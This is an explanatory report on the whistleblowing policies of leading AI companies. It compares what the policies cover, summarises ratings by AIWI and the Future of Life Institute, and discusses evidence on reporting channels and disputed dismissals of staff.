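OpenAI's policy doesn't give staff a general right to speak to the public. It lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct. In its summary of the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, and cited national security. This effectively rejects the letter's fourth principle, which no other leading company is known to have accepted either.

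The signatories wanted people to be able to go public if reporting channels failed. OpenAI's policy mentions this option only for staff in the European Union, where the law sometimes protects public disclosure. OpenAI could still argue that its channels now satisfy the signatories' compromise, and they make an immediate public disclosure harder to justify.

The policy's country appendix could also lead staff in London to underestimate their rights. It covers the EU, India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and OpenAI says there that it omitted countries whose laws add nothing or don't apply. Britain is missing, although its *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects former workers and sometimes protects disclosures to the press.

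### What the policies cover

OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025, but AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that the document covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished internal policies. In March 2026 it posted an update that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

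Meta keeps its full policy internal and publishes a summary in its code of conduct. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was also developing a process for reports of catastrophic AI risk, all of which would eventually reach its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. If an employee reported that the chief AI officer was rushing a release, that officer would therefore receive the report.

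xAI has disclosed the least. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), it explained that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. The safety framework that xAI (2026) published in June includes "employee escalation" in a list of ways the company might learn of an incident, but has no rules against retaliation.

| Company | What it has published | Former staff | Contractors | Reporting to outside authorities | Non-disparagement |
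|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy | Only under its EU terms | Covered | Allowed without telling the company first | Not mentioned in the policy; the company reports only mutual clauses |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Covered, by its own account | Covered, by its own account | Allowed, according to a 2025 rating | Given up where it would stop safety concerns |
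| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Covered, according to a 2025 rating | Covered, according to the same rating | Allowed, according to the same rating | No lifetime ban for new hires; an assurance for others after they leave |
| Meta | A summary in its code of conduct | Covered, by its own account | Covered, by its own account | Only partly explained, according to a 2025 rating | Not given up |
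| xAI | No separate policy | Not known | Not known | Little information, according to a 2025 rating | Not known |

OpenAI's policy omits most former staff, which is odd because the company's exit agreements caused the original controversy. Former employees still have whatever protection the law gives them, but outside the EU the policy adds none. The policy covers contractors, though OpenAI asks them to report misconduct to their own employer first unless it involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency.

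Companies' descriptions of their own policies also need checking. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies protect people who go to regulators, journalists or civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI answered "Full", meaning broad protection under every condition listed, but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Its published policy is much closer to the note than to the answer "Full".

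### How independent reviewers rate the policies

AIWI sent detailed criticism of OpenAI's first, three-page policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new 13-page version at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company.

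AIWI welcomed the new deadlines in particular. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. After some investigations, it may also check 30 to 45 days later whether anyone has retaliated. But these deadlines are for reports of misconduct. If someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell them when its review has finished. A researcher with an urgent concern about a model could therefore wait longer for an answer than a colleague who reports misconduct such as a false expense claim.

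AIWI also found no way to appeal against a decision, and too little detail to tell how independent the compliance team was from executives. More fundamentally, it warned that internal policies don't usually create rights that employees can enforce in court. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. If OpenAI fired someone in breach of its own policy, she might have no case unless a whistleblower law also protected her report.

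The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the policies out of 10:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Stating that NDAs and non-disparagement clauses can't block safety reports | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Protecting responsible disclosure to the media | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
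| Investigating reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Google came first overall and scored 7 for its policy on restrictive agreements. A year later, the public learned that some of its London employees had promised never to criticise the company. The score may still have been right, because the category measured Google's stated policy, and a policy can protect safety reports while a contract bans other criticism. But readers can learn little from such ratings about contracts the reviewers haven't seen. OpenAI's 10 for media disclosures also seems high given the policy it published two months later.

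The low scores for investigations matter more to someone deciding whether to report. Most of the companies told staff where to send a concern but gave few details of what would happen next. Meta's written policies improved, and its score for provisions specific to AI safety rose from 0 in 2025 to 8 in 2026.

The 2026 index also graded companies on governance and accountability, which includes their structure and their record with whistleblowers. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

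### How the channels have worked

There is very little evidence of what happens to people who use these channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* found that no major AI company published figures on how many reports it received, how it resolved them or how many of the people who made them later left. Anthropic informally shared some information about use of its system in a review with METR, and has committed to monitoring how well the system works. If it published results regularly, employees could judge how the system works in practice as well as what its rules say.

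Some insiders don't trust these systems. One person told AIWI they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. These accounts are anonymous and come from people willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so they don't show how common the problem is. But alerting managers could easily deter employees the training is meant to help.

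US securities cases offer a rough comparison. AIWI reports that about 75% of people who received awards from the SEC in 2021 had first raised their concerns internally. Among the retaliation cases the SEC documented, the share was 95%. The gap fits an obvious risk of reporting internally, since an employer can't retaliate against someone it doesn't know has complained. But the two figures describe different groups, and a high share is unsurprising because most whistleblowers start inside the company. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially ones that company lawyers run.

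Journalists also tend to hear about cases where official channels failed. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a Transformer article by a journalist who helped report on Edward Snowden's leaks, says that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with had first tried an official channel without success. People whose companies fixed the problem would have had no reason to contact him.

### Disputed dismissals

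OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive whose case Sayidali and colleagues describe, after she opposed the launch of a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. The timing makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it, since an employee can object to a product and also commit misconduct.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the three former employees who spoke out in October 2026 also linked their dismissals to concerns they had raised, while OpenAI accused them of leaking or mishandling information. Both accounts could be partly true, because a person who gathers documents to support a safety complaint may also break a confidentiality rule. The important question then is whether OpenAI would have fired someone who broke the same rule but hadn't complained.

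Google faces a comparable dispute in Britain. The Future of Life Institute reports that a DeepMind engineer of Palestinian heritage took the company to an employment tribunal. He alleged that it had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for expressing opinions.

A tribunal has already decided another case against Google, one that didn't involve AI. A senior sales employee in the UK had reported a manager for sexual boasting in front of clients. Google later sacked him for gross misconduct, then made her redundant. She called this retaliation, while Google said it was part of a normal restructuring. The judge dismissed all three of her claims. An employee can therefore fail to prove retaliation even when the company acted on her report.

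People can also raise objections internally and keep their jobs without changing anything. Alex Turner wrote in Transformer that Google's agreement with the Pentagon made "zero binding concessions" to employees with ethical concerns. Google's leaders may have seriously considered those concerns and still disagreed.
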